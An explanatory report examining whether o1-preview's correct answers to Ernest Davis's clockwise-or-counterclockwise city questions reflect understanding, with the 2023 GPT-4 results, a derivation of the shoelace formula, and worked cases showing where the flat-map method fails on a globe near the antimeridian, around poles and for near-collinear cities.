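# Whether correct answers show understanding: a language model that solves clockwise-or-counterclockwise questions about cities with a flat-map formula

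## What was the model asked, and how did it answer?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers written questions in writing. Researchers mostly judge such a program by asking it questions and counting the right answers. The count does not show how the program reached those answers. A method can get every question on a test right and still get similar questions wrong if the test leaves them out, and anyone who reads the score as a sign of understanding has to decide how much that matters.

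In October 2024 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a test of o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI had released the month before. The test included orientation questions, which ask whether three places, taken in a given order, run clockwise or counterclockwise. o1-preview put each city's latitude and longitude into the shoelace formula. This formula gives the area of a flat polygon, and the sign of the result shows the direction in which the points run. The model's answers were right, but because the Earth is not flat, the same calculation gives the wrong answer for some sets of three cities.

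### Latitude, longitude and clockwise order

Latitude measures how far north or south of the equator a place lies, from 0° at the equator to 90° at either pole. Longitude measures how far east or west it lies from the zero line, which runs through Greenwich in England. Lines of equal longitude, called meridians, run from pole to pole. They are furthest apart at the equator and meet at the poles, according to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. NOAA calls the line at 180°, on the opposite side of the Earth from Greenwich, the antimeridian.

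Calculations use plus and minus signs instead of compass letters. In the usual convention, described by the educational site Windows to the Universe, north and east are positive, and south and west are negative. Chicago, at roughly 42° north and 88° west, is written as latitude +42, longitude −88. Longitude rises to +180 going east from Greenwich and falls to −180 going west, and both numbers refer to the same line.

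Clockwise is the direction a clock's hands turn. On a map with north at the top, that means from north through east, south and west. The direction depends on the viewpoint, because someone looking at the map from behind the paper, or at the ground from inside the Earth, would see the same journey turn the other way. In a question about cities, the viewer is assumed to be looking down at the map or the ground.

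Three cities that do not lie on one line can be listed in six orders, three clockwise and three counterclockwise. Starting from a different city does not change the direction, so Chicago, New York, Atlanta turns the same way as New York, Atlanta, Chicago. Swapping two of the cities reverses the direction. With only two possible answers, guessing is right half the time.

### The test of 2023

Davis had written his orientation questions more than a year before o1-preview existed, for an experiment with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was then on leave at OpenAI. Davis and Aaronson describe the experiment in full in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins on math* (2025), a revision of a paper they first released in August 2023. In a blog post that month, *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson called the project an "adversarial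 collaboration" because he was excited about what language models would soon do, while Davis was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims.

Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, with one of two add-ons. Wolfram Alpha does mathematical computation and has large databases of facts, including the coordinates of cities. Code Interpreter let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. The test used 105 original problems: 32 numerical ones by Davis, some of them rather tedious, 20 numerical ones by Aaronson, meant to be more interesting, and 53 by Davis labeled "calculation-free". They wrote all the problems and answers before testing began, but reworded a few problems during testing to remove ambiguities.

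The relevant problems here are the calculation-free ones. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Davis described them as problems that a person who has the basic facts should be able to solve mentally, with very easy arithmetic at most. Some are about what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse. Others are about whether two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan can live 100 miles apart (they can, because the lake is long enough). Twelve of the 53 are about the orientation of three cities in the Western Hemisphere, and the authors thought that anyone who could picture the geography, or find a map, would answer them easily.

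For these twelve, the prompt given to GPT-4 began with a worked example about a map with a circle drawn through Chicago, New York City and Atlanta. In the example, the order Chicago, New York, Atlanta is clockwise, and New York, Chicago, Atlanta is counterclockwise. The first question was about Caracas in Venezuela, Amarillo in Texas, and Quebec. On a map, that route goes from the bottom right up to the left, across to the top right and back south, so it is clockwise. The second was about New Orleans, Springfield in Illinois, and Jacksonville in Florida, which is also clockwise.

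Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *"Calculation-Free" Science Problems*, a companion document, recorded what each version of GPT-4 answered:

| Cities, in the order asked | Correct answer | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas; Amarillo; Quebec | clockwise | counterclockwise (wrong) | clockwise |
| New Orleans; Springfield, Illinois; Jacksonville | clockwise | clockwise | counterclockwise (wrong) |
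| Kingston, Jamaica; Fresno; Albany | clockwise | counterclockwise (wrong) | clockwise |
| Indianapolis; Wichita; Montgomery | counterclockwise | counterclockwise | clockwise (wrong) |
| Denver; Houston; Indianapolis | counterclockwise | clockwise (wrong) | counterclockwise |
| Seattle; New York; Mazatlán | clockwise | counterclockwise (wrong) | clockwise |
| Spokane; Mexico City; Virginia Beach | counterclockwise | clockwise (wrong) | counterclockwise |
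| Sitka; Oakland; Albany | counterclockwise | counterclockwise | counterclockwise |
| Pierre; Eastport, Maine; Columbia, South Carolina | clockwise | counterclockwise (wrong) | clockwise |
| Toronto; El Paso; Key West | counterclockwise | counterclockwise | counterclockwise |
| Sitka; Omaha; Long Beach | clockwise | counterclockwise (wrong) | clockwise |
| Edmonton; New Orleans; Washington, DC | counterclockwise | counterclockwise | clockwise (wrong) |

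GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha got 5 of the 12 right and GPT-4 with Code Interpreter got 9. Tossing a coin would get 6 right on average, and 9 or more about one time in fourteen, so even the better score is weak evidence of any skill at the task. The answers were also not independent. The authors opened a new chat for each of the other problems, but they put all twelve orientation questions to each system in a single conversation, where an early answer could influence later ones.

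Something of that sort may have happened with the Wolfram Alpha version of GPT-4. The correct answer was "clockwise" for six of the twelve questions and "counterclockwise" for the other six, but this version answered "counterclockwise" nine times, including the last five in a row. It would have scored one point more if it had answered "counterclockwise" every time. Davis and Aaronson print the opening question as a choice between "counterclockwise or counterclockwise order", presumably a slip in the write-up. If GPT-4 saw those words, they might explain why it favored "counterclockwise", although the version with Code Interpreter slightly favored "clockwise".

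For the first question, GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha three times and got the latitude and longitude of Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec, but did no calculation with them. It wrote that if we "visualize" the cities on a map we can see that they run counterclockwise, which is false. Davis and Aaronson report that the other eleven outputs were similar. The version with Code Interpreter ran no code on any of the twelve questions, so its score of 9 out of 12 is really that of GPT-4 on its own. On the first question, it did not look up coordinates either. It wrote that Caracas is in northern South America, Amarillo in the south of North America and Quebec in eastern Canada, mentioned "a mental image or a sketch", and gave the correct answer.

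This fits a pattern across the 105 problems. Davis and Aaronson found both systems strongest on problems that a single formula solves, and often weak on problems where a person would picture the situation. They put the overall performance at about the level of a middling undergraduate, though, oddly, the systems failed some problems that a middling high school student should find easy. Because their collection was small and unsystematic, they wrote that even if one system had got everything right and the other had failed abjectly, that would hardly justify concluding that the first "understands" the subject and the second does not.

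### o1-preview and the shoelace formula

In September 2024 Davis went back to the same collection with o1-preview, the first public release in a line of models that OpenAI trains to work through a problem at length before they answer. This time the model did calculate. It assigned each city its longitude and latitude, treated the two numbers as the x and y of a point on a flat sheet, and read the direction off the sign of the shoelace formula. (Applying the formula to raw coordinates in this way is the flat-map method.)

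In 2023, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha also had three pairs of coordinates, but it went wrong at the last step, getting a direction from the numbers. The formula does that step. It lets a model solve with a single formula a question that people answer by picturing a map, and GPT-4 was already best at problems that a single formula can solve.

Davis ran only three of the twelve questions and inferred from o1-preview's method that it would get the other nine right as well. The three correct answers would not support that conclusion on their own, since random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The inference depends on the method, which works for these cities because the shoelace formula, given the correct coordinates, finds the right direction for all twelve sets. The cities all lie between about 10° and 57° north and between about 67° and 135° west, where a flat map is accurate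 enough for this purpose, and none is near the antimeridian.

The inference assumes that o1-preview would have used the same method on the nine questions Davis never asked, with no mistakes in the coordinates or arithmetic. Language models can treat similar questions differently from one occasion to the next. The inference also assumes that the written working shows how the model reached its answer, which Davis and Aaronson warned in 2023 is not always true. The inference is still reasonable, but a perfect score reported for o1-preview on these questions combines three actual answers with predictions for the other nine.

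Davis did not know where the model had learned the procedure. The shoelace formula is old and appears in many textbooks, so the model could certainly have learned it from them. He also noted that his problems had been online since 2023, so o1-preview might have been trained on them, though he doubted that this had affected the outcome much. Davis and Aaronson (2023) created the project's web site on August 10 of that year, and it linked to the problems, their solutions and the outputs of both versions of GPT-4. A model that had memorised this material could repeat the correct answers, but it could not have learned the formula from it, because the published solutions to the orientation questions are one word each and the GPT-4 outputs describe an act of visualizing.

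### Three questions that nobody seems to have asked

Davis saw that the method would not work for every question about clockwise order, and he proposed three further probes but did not run them. One is the sequence San Francisco, Tokyo, Perth. The short way from San Francisco to Tokyo runs west across the Pacific, but the raw longitudes put San Francisco (about −122) far to the left of Tokyo (about +140), so the formula gives the wrong direction.

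His other two suggestions were to ask about tracing the border of France and about drawing the digit 6. To use the shoelace formula on a border, a model must first choose points along it and put them in the order of travel. A handwritten 6 has no latitude or longitude. Most people know without using numbers that they draw it counterclockwise, starting at the top, going down the left side and closing the loop from the right. A model could still invent coordinates for the stroke and apply the formula to them, but it would first have to know the stroke's shape.

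The three probes would have taken little effort to run, and failures on them would have meant different things. A wrong answer about Perth would be consistent with a model that understood clockwise order but computed it poorly on a globe, while a wrong answer about the digit 6 would be harder to explain that way. Nobody appears to have published a run of any of the probes as of December 2026. *Reports on Informal Experiments*, a list on Davis's web site that goes up to July 2025, has no entry for them or for a later run of the twelve city questions.

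o1-preview itself is a model of 2024, and its successors have long surpassed it. By July 2025 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 of 42 points. Davis (2025), in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems from high school and introductory undergraduate math*, tried three variants of ChatGPT that June, o3 and o4-mini-high with and without web search, and the best of them scored about 83%, far above the results of 2023 and 2024. All three missed a satellite problem from the 2023 collection, which depends on the difference between being directly above a place at 40° north and being in the plane that contains the 40° north circle (a satellite 24,000 kilometres up, travelling south, reaches that plane only when it is above about 8° north). The twenty problems included no orientation questions, so they leave open what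 these models would have done with San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth.

o1-preview gave correct answers using a method that anyone can write down and check. The method is reliable on the questions the model was asked, but it fails on others that a person would regard as the same task. Did the correct answers show that o1-preview understood what it means for three places on Earth to lie in clockwise order, or only that it had a formula that was never tested on the questions where it fails? The same puzzle remains when a stronger model replaces o1-preview.

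## How does the formula turn coordinates into a direction?

Imagine the three places as points on graph paper, with x increasing to the right and y increasing upwards. In the order of travel they are (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃). For a triangle, the shoelace formula comes down to one line:

twice the signed area = (x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) − (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)

A signed area is an ordinary area with a sign that is plus if the route runs counterclockwise and minus if it runs clockwise. If the three points lie on one line, the area is zero and the route is neither clockwise nor counterclockwise.

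### Where the sign comes from

The derivation needs only the rule that a triangle's area is half its base times its height. Let a and b be the distances right and up from the first point to the second, and c and d the same distances from the first point to the third. The formula is ad − bc.

Sliding the third point parallel to the line through the first two doesn't change the triangle's area, because the base and height stay the same. When the third point is directly above or below the first, it has moved c to the left. The line rises by b/a for every unit to the right, so the point has also dropped by bc/a, and its height above the first point is now h = d − bc/a. The triangle has a vertical side of length h and a width of a, so twice its area is a × h, which is ad − bc.

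The product a × h is positive whenever the third point is on the left of someone walking from the first point to the second. If the second point is to the right of the first, a is positive and the walker's left is above the line, where h is positive. If the second point is to the left of the first, a is negative and the walker's left is below the line, where h is also negative, so the product is still positive. If the walker goes straight up or down the page, a is zero and the division by a is impossible, but the formula reduces to −bc, which follows the same rule. A walker who turns left to reach the third point also turns left at the other two corners, and so goes round counterclockwise.

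*Lecture Notes on Geometric Robustness* (Shewchuk, 2013) describes this calculation as an orientation test that most geometric software uses. Rotating the axes does not change the sign, so a map with south at the top gives the same answer as one with north at the top. Mirroring the map or swapping any two of the points reverses the sign.

The sign also gives the direction of travel around the circle in Davis and Aaronson's 2023 prompt. On a flat map, exactly one circle passes through any three points that are not on a straight line, and a traveller who visits them in order goes round the circle in the same direction as round the triangle.

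### More than three corners

Multiplying out the brackets gives a longer version:

x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ + x₂y₃ − x₃y₂ + x₃y₁ − x₁y₃

The name "shoelace" comes from the criss-cross pattern of these multiplications when the coordinates are written in two columns. Each pair of terms corresponds to one side of the triangle and equals twice the signed area of a second triangle, formed by that side and the point (0, 0). A polygon with more corners has one pair for each side. Where the triangles formed with (0, 0) extend outside the polygon, their positive and negative areas cancel, so the sum is twice the signed area of the polygon.

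In one question that Davis proposed but did not run, a traveller follows the border of France from the Belgian end of the Channel coast, down the Atlantic side, along Spain and the Mediterranean, and back up the eastern border. Dunkirk, Brest, Biarritz, Perpignan, Nice and Strasbourg roughly outline this route. With longitude as x and latitude as y, the six sides contribute about 345.7, −118.3, −194.5, −185.0, 13.9 and 281.2. The total is +143.0, so the journey is counterclockwise.

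Davis also offered "self-intersecting" as a possible answer to that question, but the sign doesn't show whether a route crosses itself. A figure-of-eight route goes round one loop clockwise and the other counterclockwise, and the formula returns the difference between the two areas. This problem does not arise with three cities, because a triangle's sides cannot cross.

### Chicago, New York, Atlanta

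The cities in the prompt's worked example make a good check on the formula. With longitude first, the coordinates are:

| City | x (longitude) | y (latitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | −87.63 | 41.88 |
| New York | −74.01 | 40.71 |
| Atlanta | −84.39 | 33.75 |

New York is 13.62 degrees east of Chicago and 1.17 degrees south of it. Atlanta is 3.24 degrees east of Chicago and 8.13 degrees south. The formula gives

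(13.62)(−8.13) − (3.24)(−1.17) = −110.73 + 3.79 = −106.94

The result is negative, so the order is clockwise. Going from New York to Chicago to Atlanta gives +106.94, so that order is counterclockwise. Both results match the directions given in the prompt.

The coordinates don't need to be very accurate. Rounding them all to whole degrees changes the result only to −108. For the result to be zero, Atlanta would have to be almost eight degrees further north, in northern Ohio, on the line between Chicago and New York.

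Arithmetic errors can matter more. Shewchuk warns that the longer version of the formula can be very inaccurate when a polygon is small compared with its distance from the point (0, 0), and recommends subtracting the coordinates first. Here the largest product in the longer version is 3,567, and an error of about 3% in it could change the sign of the answer. In the shorter version, the same percentage error in the largest product would change the result by only about 3.

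The order of the two coordinates matters too. People usually give latitude before longitude, while graph paper puts x before y. Someone who uses latitude as x and longitude as y gets

(−1.17)(3.24) − (−8.13)(13.62) = +106.94

and concludes that the order is counterclockwise. Exchanging the two coordinates reflects the map in a diagonal line, so it reverses every answer. Leaving out the minus signs on western longitudes also makes a mirror image, this time with east and west exchanged. A model that consistently made either mistake would get all twelve of the 2023 questions wrong, even though it was close to having a perfect method. A model that made both would get all twelve right, because the second reflection undoes the first.

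### A flat formula on a round Earth

Plotting longitude as x and latitude as y produces a map that cartographers call the plate carrée, French for "flat square". It is the simplest form of the equirectangular projection, and a projection is a rule for transferring the Earth's surface to a flat sheet. Lines of longitude become evenly spaced vertical lines, and lines of latitude become horizontal lines with the same spacing. According to *An album of map projections* (Snyder and Voxland, 1989), the Greek scholar Eratosthenes may have invented the projection in the third century BC, and mapmakers used it often in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries.

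The map stretches the land from east to west. A degree of longitude has the same width everywhere on the map, but on the ground it gets shorter towards the poles, in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. The map therefore stretches the land by a factor of about 1.3 at Chicago and 1.8 at Sitka in Alaska. Snyder and Voxland show that small circles of equal size on the globe become ellipses everywhere except at the equator, and that the ellipses differ in area.

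This makes the formula unreliable for measuring land area. For the triangle between Chicago, New York and Atlanta, it gives 53.5 "square degrees". Treating every degree as about 111 kilometres long, the length of a degree of latitude, converts this to 661,000 square kilometres. The true area is about 509,000, so the result is about 30% too high.

The direction is still correct because stretching a map does not turn it into a mirror image. East stays to the right and north stays at the top, so someone walking clockwise round a field also moves clockwise on the map.

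Stretching the map uniformly from east to west multiplies every x by the same positive number k. Each of the two products in the formula contains one difference between x values and one between y values, so each is multiplied by k. The whole result is therefore multiplied by k too, and its sign stays the same. For the three American cities, a sensible value of k is 0.78, the cosine of their average latitude. The result goes from −106.9 to −83.4, which leaves the direction unchanged, and the area it implies falls to about 515,000 square kilometres, close to the true figure. Snyder and Voxland describe the other equirectangular maps as plate carrée maps compressed from east to west in this way, so all equirectangular maps give the same answer to an orientation question.

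No single value of k is exactly right for a whole triangle, because the stretching varies with latitude. As a result, a straight line on the map is usually not the shortest path on the ground, which follows a great circle (a circle on the globe centred on the Earth's centre). Between Chicago and New York, the shortest path runs at most about a fifth of a degree north of the straight line on the map. Replacing the straight line with that path could change the triangle's direction only if Atlanta lay between the two, and Atlanta is nearly eight degrees to the south.

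### Cities that nobody asked about

The formula doesn't refer to any particular city. A model that had only memorised answers would need more than 166 million of them to cover every set of three from a thousand cities. The flat-map method needs only two numbers for each city, and it can handle a town that has never appeared in a question about clockwise order.

This generality distinguishes the method from memorised answers, but it does not show how o1-preview arrived at it. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, called it a "somewhat obscure procedure" and said the model might have put it together from other procedures. The central step is not obscure to programmers, since Shewchuk's notes present it as a standard test. The model may have had to add only the modest but useful idea of using longitude and latitude as the coordinates.

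For the twelve questions of 2023, the formula gives these results, with longitude as x:

| Cities, in the order asked | Twice the signed area, in square degrees | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Caracas; Amarillo; Quebec | −1,162 | clockwise |
| New Orleans; Springfield, Illinois; Jacksonville | −83 | clockwise |
| Kingston, Jamaica; Fresno; Albany | −1,118 | clockwise |
| Indianapolis; Wichita; Montgomery | +82 | counterclockwise |
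| Denver; Houston; Indianapolis | +188 | counterclockwise |
| Seattle; New York; Mazatlán | −1,067 | clockwise |
| Spokane; Mexico City; Virginia Beach | +972 | counterclockwise |
| Sitka; Oakland; Albany | +997 | counterclockwise |
| Pierre; Eastport, Maine; Columbia, South Carolina | −356 | clockwise |
| Toronto; El Paso; Key West | +489 | counterclockwise |
| Sitka; Omaha; Long Beach | −647 | clockwise |
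| Edmonton; New Orleans; Washington, DC | +517 | counterclockwise |

All twelve directions match the published answers because the cities are far from the antimeridian, so the difference in longitude between any two of them is their real east-west distance in degrees.

The triangles are also wide enough that the Earth's curve doesn't matter. In the two smallest, every city is at least six and a half degrees from the line through the other two, while the shortest paths between the cities deviate from the map's straight lines by only about a third of a degree. The shortest path from Sitka to Albany deviates by a little over five degrees, but it bends north, and Oakland, the third city in that question, is about sixteen degrees south of the line.

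## Where does the method fail on a globe, and why?

Davis expected the flat-map method to fail on the route from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth, Western Australia, and back to San Francisco, but he gave no figures. The calculations below, for this route and all the others, are original to this report. They use city coordinates rounded to two decimal places, and readers can check them with a scientific calculator.

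### What "clockwise" means on a globe

Davis and Aaronson's prompt relied on a map, and for North American cities any ordinary map with north at the top gives the same answer. For San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, the choice of map matters. On a wall map with Greenwich in the middle, San Francisco is on the left and the other two are on the right, so the route looks clockwise. On a map with the Pacific in the middle, San Francisco is on the right and the route looks counterclockwise. Someone who took the prompt literally could defend either answer, so Davis's claim that the formula gets this route wrong must refer to the route on the Earth's surface, not on a map.

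The shape of the globe also causes a difficulty, because a closed route on a sphere has no natural inside. On an endless flat sheet, a closed route has a finite inside and an infinite outside. Microsoft's *In or Out?* explains how software uses this difference to test whether a point is inside. The software follows a line from the point out to infinity and counts how often the line crosses the route. An odd number means that the point is inside. A sphere has no infinity for the line to reach, so this test doesn't work there. If the route is the equator, there is no reason to call the northern half the inside rather than the southern half.

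Any loop on a globe encloses two regions, one on each side. A farmer who walks counterclockwise round a field keeps the field on the left and the rest of the world on the right, and is therefore also walking clockwise round the rest of the world. The developers of S2 Geometry, a free software library for geometry on a sphere, write that the words clockwise and counterclockwise do not really apply to polygons there, so they define the inside as the region on the left. According to S2 Geometry's *basic types*, the library treats a clockwise loop round a small area as a counterclockwise loop round a very large one, though it also has a function that reverses a loop enclosing more than half the sphere. According to Microsoft's *Polygon*, the database program SQL Server has an older mode that avoids the ambiguity by rejecting any shape larger than a hemisphere.

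A question about three cities needs a similar convention. The shorter great-circle arcs between each pair of cities divide the globe into two regions. The right answer is the direction in which the route runs around the smaller region, seen from above the ground.

This convention settles every case except three places on the same great circle, such as three towns on the equator. Any other three places lie inside one hemisphere, with none on its edge, so one of the two regions is always smaller than a hemisphere. Drawing the circle from the 2023 prompt on a globe and looking down on its smaller side gives the same answer. Davis did not state a convention, but this one matches how people normally think of a trip between cities, and it makes his claim about Perth true.

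### The spherical test

Treat the Earth as a perfect sphere with a radius of 1. (S2's developers put the largest distortion from doing so at 0.56%.) Each place then has three coordinates, measured from the centre of the Earth:

(cos lat × cos lon, cos lat × sin lon, sin lat)

The first number is the distance from the centre towards the point where the equator meets the Greenwich meridian, the second is the distance towards the point on the equator at 90° east, and the third is the distance towards the North Pole. The arrow from the centre to the place has length 1, which makes it a unit vector.

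Let P, Q and R be the unit vectors of the three places, in the order of travel. The calculation has two steps. The first combines P and Q into another vector, N:

N = (P₂Q₃ − P₃Q₂, P₃Q₁ − P₁Q₃, P₁Q₂ − P₂Q₁)

N is at right angles to both P and Q, and it points to the left of someone who travels from P to Q by the shorter arc. For example, on a trip east along the equator from P = (1, 0, 0) to Q = (0, 1, 0), N is (0, 0, 1), the North Pole, which is on the traveller's left. Turning the globe turns all three arrows together, so the same holds for any two places.

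The second step compares N with the third place:

determinant = N₁R₁ + N₂R₂ + N₃R₃

The determinant is positive if R is to the left of the great circle from P to Q, which makes the route counterclockwise. It is negative if R is to the right, which makes the route clockwise, and zero if all three places are on one great circle. The spherical test works like the shoelace formula, but uses a great circle instead of a straight line on the map.

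Google's *predicates.go* (2016), part of a version of S2 in the programming language Go, contains the same test with the same meaning for each sign. When places are almost exactly in line, the determinant can be so close to zero that rounding errors could change its sign. In that case, the program recalculates it more precisely.

For Chicago, New York and Atlanta, the determinant is −0.025, so the order is clockwise, which matches the flat formula's result. The spherical test gives the published answers to all twelve of the 2023 questions. It works across the antimeridian because sines and cosines repeat every 360°. For example, longitudes of −122.42° and 237.58° describe the same meridian and produce the same unit vector.

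### San Francisco, Tokyo, Perth

| City | Latitude | Longitude | Unit vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 37.77 | −122.42 | (−0.424, −0.667, 0.612) |
| Tokyo | 35.68 | 139.69 | (−0.619, 0.525, 0.583) |
| Perth | −31.95 | 115.86 | (−0.370, 0.764, −0.529) |

With the raw coordinates, the shoelace formula gives

(262.11)(−69.72) − (238.28)(−2.09) = −18,274.3 + 498.0 = −17,776.3

The result is negative, which means clockwise. The formula and the arithmetic are correct, but the flat map gives the wrong routes. Its line from San Francisco to Tokyo runs east for 262 degrees of longitude, over the Atlantic, Europe and Asia, instead of 98 degrees west over the Pacific. Its line from Perth back to San Francisco also goes the long way round, covering 238 degrees instead of 122.

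Writing San Francisco's longitude as 237.58 puts the city on the correct side of the Pacific:

(−97.89)(−69.72) − (−121.72)(−2.09) = 6,824.9 − 254.4 = +6,570.5

The route is now counterclockwise. The spherical test agrees, without any adjustment of the longitudes. From San Francisco and Tokyo, N is (−0.711, −0.132, −0.636), and combining it with Perth gives

0.263 − 0.101 + 0.337 = +0.499

The sign makes sense on a globe. The shortest path to Tokyo curves over the North Pacific, reaching about 49° north. A traveller flying west along it has south on the left, so Perth, which is far to the south, is also on the left.

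### Why some crossings do no harm

The shoelace formula for three points can also be written with each longitude on its own:

twice the signed area = x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)

Adding 360 to one longitude therefore changes the result by 360 times the difference in latitude between the other two places. Tokyo and Perth are 67.63 degrees of latitude apart, and 360 × 67.63 is about 24,347, which is the difference between −17,776.3 and +6,570.5.

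A change of that size matters only if it flips the sign of the result. On a map that repeats sideways, two copies of San Francisco are 360 degrees apart. The line through Tokyo and Perth, extended a little to the north, reaches San Francisco's latitude at about 140° east, between the two copies. The copies are on opposite sides of the line, so they give opposite answers. If both were on the same side, they would give the same answer.

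Auckland, Seattle and Minneapolis show the harmless case. The coordinates are (−36.85, 174.76), (47.61, −122.33) and (44.98, −93.27), with latitude first. The short way from Auckland to Seattle crosses the antimeridian, and so does the way back from Minneapolis. The flat-map method draws both of these legs in the wrong direction, and yet it gives

(−297.09)(81.83) − (−268.03)(84.46) = −24,310.9 + 22,637.8 = −1,673.1

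Changing Auckland's longitude to −185.24, its position on a map centered on the Pacific, changes the result to −2,619.9. Both results indicate a clockwise order, and the determinant, −0.22, confirms it.

Seattle and Minneapolis differ by only 2.63 degrees of latitude, so shifting Auckland by 360 degrees changes the result by only 947. The line through the two cities is nearly level. It would have to run east for more than two full widths of the repeating map to reach Auckland's latitude, so both copies of Auckland are on the same side of it. The method is most likely to fail when the two cities that share a side of the antimeridian lie roughly north and south of each other, as Tokyo and Perth do. If the two cities had exactly the same latitude, moving the third by 360 degrees would change nothing.

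### Counting longitude from 0 to 360

The repair that worked for San Francisco can be generalized by adding 360 to every negative longitude, so that longitudes run from 0 to 360 going east from Greenwich. PostGIS has a function that does this in databases, *ST_ShiftLongitude*. The sf package for the statistical language R has *st_shift_longitude*, which is meant to keep Alaska from appearing partly on the far left and partly on the far right of a map.

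The rule moves the break in the numbers from the antimeridian to Greenwich, where a lot more people live. Madrid is at (40.42, −3.70), Rome at (41.90, 12.50) and Algiers at (36.75, 3.06). Algiers is south of the line between the other two, so the order Madrid, Rome, Algiers is clockwise. The raw coordinates give the right answer:

(16.20)(−3.67) − (6.76)(1.48) = −59.5 − 10.0 = −69.5

The determinant is −0.017, also clockwise. With longitudes from 0 to 360, Madrid moves to 356.30, at the opposite edge of the map from Rome and Algiers, and the result becomes

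(−343.80)(−3.67) − (−353.24)(1.48) = 1,261.7 + 522.8 = +1,784.5

A model that had learned to count from 0 to 360 would get Perth right and Madrid wrong.

A better method is to cut the map separately for each question, in the widest gap between the three cities' longitudes around the globe. For San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, that gap is the 238 degrees from San Francisco east to Perth. For Madrid, Rome and Algiers, it is the 344 degrees from Rome east to Madrid. Whenever the widest gap is more than 180 degrees, this cut makes every side of the triangle go the short way in longitude.

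### Routes round a pole

Sometimes no gap in longitude between neighboring places is as wide as 180 degrees. The shorter arcs between the places then enclose the North or South Pole, so wherever a flat map with latitude running up the side is cut, the cut crosses one of those arcs.

Take the points (60° N, 120° W), (70° N, 0°) and (60° N, 120° E). Each is 120 degrees east of the one before, and the last leg continues east across the antimeridian to the start. To someone looking down on the North Pole, travel to the east is counterclockwise, and the determinant is +0.46. The flat formula gives

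(120)(0) − (240)(10) = −2,400

which is clockwise. On the map, the route rises to the point at 70° N, comes down again, and returns along the bottom from right to left, although a real traveller never turns west.

Counting longitude from 0 to 360 fixes this example, but only by luck. The longitudes become 240, 0 and 120, and the result is +1,200. Moving the cut changes which place is in the middle of the map, and that can change the answer. For a route that goes east round the North Pole, the formula is always wrong when the middle place is the one nearest the pole, and always right when it is the one furthest from the pole.

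An alternative is to measure the other two longitudes from the first place, always going the short way around. This works for Perth and Madrid, but on a route around the pole the answer depends on which place is listed first. Starting at (60° N, 120° W) gives +1,200, while starting the same route at (70° N, 0°) gives −2,400. The starting point doesn't affect a loop's direction, so these opposite signs can't both be right.

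If all three places are at 60° N, the flat formula gives zero, because they lie on a straight line on the map. Shifting longitudes by 360 degrees doesn't change this, because the effect of each shift is proportional to a difference in latitude, and the latitudes here are equal. The determinant for such a route, with the places 120 degrees of longitude apart, is +0.56.

These failures also occur with cities. Anchorage (61.22, −149.90), Reykjavik (64.15, −21.94) and Yakutsk in Siberia (62.03, 129.73) also surround the North Pole. They run counterclockwise in that order, with a determinant of +0.43, but the flat-map formula gives −716 from the raw coordinates, which means clockwise.

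### Places almost in line

The flat-map method can also fail far from the antimeridian and the poles. Consider (50° N, 0°), (50° N, 90° E) and (55° N, 45° E). The flat formula gives

(90)(5) − (45)(0) = +450

which means counterclockwise, because the third point is above the level line through the other two. On the globe, the shortest path between the first two points does not follow the 50th parallel. It curves north and reaches about 59.3° N at the halfway point. The third point is four degrees south of that path, the determinant is −0.061, and the route is clockwise.

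The same thing happens with real cities, such as Paris (48.86, 2.35), Irkutsk (52.29, 104.30) and Moscow (55.76, 37.62). Moscow is 5.7 degrees north of the straight line between Paris and Irkutsk on the map, but 5.7 degrees south of the shortest path between them on the globe. The flat formula gives +582 and the spherical test gives −0.082, so they disagree about the direction.

If the three longitudes, as written, span less than 180 degrees, the flat-map method fails only when the place with the middle longitude lies between the straight map line and the great-circle arc that join the other two. If they span more than 180 degrees, the method may fail, as it does with Perth, or still give the right answer, as it does with Auckland.

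Failures like the Moscow one are easier to excuse because they depend on joining the cities by shortest paths, and another respectable convention gives the opposite answer. In *The GeoJSON Format*, a standard that many web maps use to store shapes, Butler, Daly and colleagues (2016) define the line between two positions as straight in longitude and latitude, and warn that it may differ markedly from the shortest path on the ground. By that definition, the route Paris, Irkutsk, Moscow is counterclockwise. The answer for Perth is wrong under both conventions, because that route crosses the Pacific and is counterclockwise whether the cities are joined by straight map lines or by great-circle arcs.

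### What mapmakers do about it

Butler and colleagues keep the flat map and make rules for its edges. They require longitude before latitude, which prevents the mirror-image error, and they require the outer boundary of a shape to run counterclockwise. They recommend cutting a shape in two where it crosses the antimeridian.

The San Francisco triangle shows why cutting works. The cut runs along the 180° line from about 4.8° N to 36.5° N. It leaves a triangle with San Francisco at one corner on the American side, and a four-sided piece with Tokyo and Perth at two of its corners on the Asian side. Neither piece crosses the 180° line, so the shoelace formula works on each. It gives +1,828 for the triangle and +4,742 for the four-sided piece. Both are counterclockwise, and they add up to the +6,570 of the corrected calculation.

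Butler and colleagues use the order of a simple box's western and eastern longitudes to show whether it crosses the antimeridian. A box around the islands of Fiji runs from 177 in the west to −178 in the east. Because the western number is larger, software that follows the standard treats the box as 5 degrees wide and crossing the antimeridian. If the numbers were reversed, the box would be 355 degrees wide and cover almost everything except Fiji.

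Real map data often violate these rules, according to Gadomski and Hartzell's *antimeridian* (2025), which describes their Python package for repairing such data. The usual cause is software that converts coordinates from another map projection without checking for the break at 180°. They add that before satellites, mapmakers could mostly avoid the problem because few people live along the 180° line and few maps crossed it.

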